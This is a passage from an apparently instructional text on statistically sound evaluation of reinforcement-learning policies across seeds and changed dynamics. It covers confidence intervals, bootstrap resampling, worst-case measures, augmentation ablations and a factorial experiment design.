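| Difference | 1,295 | 137 |
| Standard error of the difference | 393 | 248 |
| t | 3.3 | 0.55 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 340 to 2,250 | −440 to 720 |

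With five seeds per method, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level if t exceeds about 2.4. The HalfCheetah gain is clear, although its size is very uncertain. The Walker2d result shows no significant difference, but the interval includes a gain of 700 points, so it doesn't show that the methods are equal.

n must be the number of independently trained policies, which is five per method for Walker2d. Each policy was tested under 25 dynamics, giving 125 results per method. Using n = 125 with the same standard deviations would raise t from 0.55 to 2.8 and make the difference look significant. This would be wrong because the results are not independent, since a lucky seed can raise all 25 of its policy's results together.

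The test also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with five seeds and often false.

### Intervals and failed runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. They then repeatedly drew small groups of runs to imitate published experiments, most of which had used three or five runs. The median score varied so much between groups that measuring it reliably would have taken roughly 50 to 100 runs. They recommend reporting intervals instead of relying on a significance threshold.

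They suggest calculating intervals with a *stratified bootstrap*:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as the experiment had, at random and with replacement, so the same run can appear more than once.
2. Calculate the average over all the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

This worked well with ten runs per task, but with three the intervals were too narrow. Each Atari game had its own training runs, but in a robustness test one policy usually faces every set of dynamics. The analyst should therefore draw whole seeds instead, with all their results, because drawing separately for each set of dynamics repeats the n = 125 mistake.

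Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme scores than the ordinary average is, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement.

An interval around an average shows how precisely researchers have measured the average, not how much individual policies differ. With enough runs, the interval becomes very narrow even if a third of the policies fail. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this point with 100 runs of both PPO and soft actor-critic on each of 59 control tasks. The scores were consistent with a normal distribution in only about 32% of cases.

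On one pendulum task, about 30% of PPO runs failed, and their scores fell more than one standard deviation below the average. As a simplified example, if 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 800, the average is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so the range of one standard deviation around the average is 193 to 927, which excludes every failed run.

Tanaka and Mahmood instead measure spread as

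(95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

If the highest or lowest possible score is unknown, the most extreme observed score is used instead. On 21 control tasks, the average spread across seeds was 29% for PPO, 20% for soft actor-critic, and 12% and 18% for two algorithms that plan with a learned dynamics model, so using a learned model doesn't have to make results less consistent. But these scores come from the training environments, and the spread could differ under changed dynamics.

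Five seeds are too few to measure rare failures. If 30% of runs fail, all five seeds will succeed about one time in six. If 10% fail, all five will succeed 59% of the time, and an engineer would need 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### When an average over dynamics hides failures

In the HalfCheetah tests by Ball and colleagues, MOPO's average return was 3,447. Under some combinations of mass and damping, however, its returns were often below 1,000, which meant the robot was failing to run.

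Suppose one policy scores 3,000 under all 49 combinations, while another scores 3,500 under 42 of them and 0 under the other seven:

| Measure | Steady policy | Uneven policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Interquartile mean | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| 10th percentile | 3,000 | 0 |
| Worst case | 3,000 | 0 |
| Share of combinations above 1,000 | 100% | 86% |
| Average shortfall from a target of 3,000 | 0 | 429 |

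The averages are equal, but the interquartile mean is higher for the policy that fails, because this measure discards the failures as extreme scores. The interquartile mean is useful for summarizing many training runs, but it is a poor measure of whether a policy copes with every condition. Agarwal and colleagues also propose two measures that count the failures. A *performance profile* plots the share of scores above each possible value, and the *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from a target.

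The worst case is the most direct measure of safety, but it is sensitive to noise. If an engineer runs one episode under each of 49 dynamics and the policy is equally good under all of them, the lowest score will still be about 2.2 standard deviations below the average. Running new episodes under the dynamics that scored lowest corrects this. A lower quantile, such as the 10th percentile, is less noisy but can miss a single dangerous condition.

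The worst case should also be calculated for each policy before averaging over seeds. Suppose the policy trained with one seed scores 100 on a light cart and 0 on a heavy one, and the policy trained with another does the opposite. Averaging over seeds first gives 50 on each cart, so the worst case appears to be 50. But the engineer will deploy only one policy, and each policy fails completely on one of the carts.

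### Whether augmentation narrows the spread between seeds

Augmentation could reduce or increase the variation across seeds. If the cart's training also included mass 1.5, the rule that stops pushing at 0.67 would lose reward, so training would favour better rules and the policies from different seeds would become more alike. But varied dynamics also make the task harder to learn, so training may fail on some seeds even if it would have succeeded on all of them with the original task.

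Ball and colleagues' standard deviations give no clear answer:

| Training data | HalfCheetah, MOPO | HalfCheetah, augmented | Walker2d, MOPO | Walker2d, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 112 | 197 | 103 | 139 |
| Mixed | 218 | 122 | 95 | 206 |
| Medium | 89 | 106 | 337 | 440 |
| Medium-expert | 766 | 432 | 334 | 316 |

The standard deviation across seeds rose in five comparisons and fell in three. With five seeds per method, and if scores are normally distributed, one standard deviation would have to be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The largest ratio here is 2.2, so none of the eight changes is significant by this test.

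A narrow spread across seeds can mean that every policy performs badly. When Cha and colleagues tested their humanoid on a soft mat, all the policies trained with domain randomization fell. To catch such cases, Tanaka and Mahmood check the median score alongside the spread.

A high fraction of synthetic data can also widen the spread across seeds. In the BiTrajDiff experiments, it did so for IQL, but the other two algorithms showed no comparable increase.

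The largest recent ablation of this kind concerns changes in appearance, not dynamics. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) train policies from camera images and test them with new colours, backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. Their method shifts every training image by a few pixels (a weak change), then blends half of the images with unrelated photographs (a strong change). The dynamics model is trained so that its predictions from both halves match the next image with only the weak change, which gives training a stable target.

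They varied the share of strongly changed images on two tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and two from Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks:

| Share of images with the strong change | Control Suite return | Robosuite return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 690 ± 301 | 113 ± 122 |
| 20% | 795 ± 238 | 179 ± 173 |
| 33% | 778 ± 238 | 192 ± 167 |
| 50% | 823 ± 219 | 238 ± 189 |
| 67% | 732 ± 275 | 209 ± 181 |
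| 100% | 516 ± 370 | 189 ± 157 |

On the Control Suite, an even mixture gave the highest return and the smallest spread. Using only the strong change, without the small shift, gave a return of 424 ± 422 under the easier visual changes. Park and colleagues describe this training as highly unstable and "seed-dependent".

The figures after ± appear to combine variation across tasks and visual changes with variation across the ten seeds, so they don't prove that results differed between seeds. If every seed scored 850 on one task and 0 on the other, the result would be 425 ± 425 with no variation between seeds. However, the learning curves for this version had wide confidence intervals, which suggests that runs differed. On Robosuite, the even mixture had the largest absolute spread but the smallest relative to its average.

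A stable training target may be harder to provide when the dynamics change. Blending a photograph into an image leaves the robot's next movement unchanged, so the original next image is still a correct target. But changing the cart's mass changes its next velocity, so training the model to predict the original velocity would teach it to ignore the change in mass. Park and colleagues leave changes in dynamics to future work.

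### A test that separates diversity, ratio and seed

Many experiments change several things at once, such as the range of dynamics and the amount of generated data. A *factorial design* tests every combination. For the cart, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose three kinds of generated data: faithful copies of the recorded dynamics, a narrow range of masses and a wide range.
2. Combine each with synthetic fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and add a baseline with no generated data. This gives ten training conditions.
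3. Train ten seeds per condition, or 100 policies in total. Retrain the learned dynamics model for each seed, because policies trained in the same model share its errors.
4. Keep the recordings, batch size, number of updates and number of distinct carts the same wherever the design allows. Faithful copies are the exception, since they describe only one cart.
5. Test every policy on the same grid of dynamics, from the same starting states. Include the original cart, masses inside and outside the training ranges, and a change such as drag that no training condition contains.
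6. For each policy, calculate the average return and the 10th percentile over the grid. Only then compare the ten seeds in each condition.

The faithful copies separate the effect of using generated data from the effect of varying the dynamics. If returns fall at r = 0.75 even with faithful copies, the cause is the generator's errors or the smaller share of real data. Any further difference between faithful and varied data at the same fraction comes from the varied dynamics, including the larger number of carts. Comparing the narrow and wide ranges isolates the effect of the range's width.

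The best range may also depend on the fraction. Suppose the wide range beats the narrow one by 300 points at r = 0.25 but loses by 200 at r = 0.75. The wide range is 50 points better on average, but the better choice changes with r. Testing for this change means testing the 500-point difference between the two effects, which is harder to measure because it combines the errors of four averages. With a standard deviation of 390 in each condition and ten independent seeds, its standard error is about 250, so even a 500-point difference would be only borderline significant.

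The number of seeds should depend on the smallest gain that matters. Given the variation across seeds in Ball and colleagues' Walker2d comparison on medium data, detecting a 400-point gain with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 16 seeds per method, and detecting the observed 137-point gain would take about 130. If running that many seeds takes too much compute, testing two ranges and two fractions with enough seeds is more informative than testing nine combinations with three seeds each.

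Picking the best of ten conditions by score also favours one that scored well partly by luck. The engineer should therefore choose the condition on one set of test dynamics, then retrain it and the baseline with new seeds and compare them on dynamics that were not used to make the choice.
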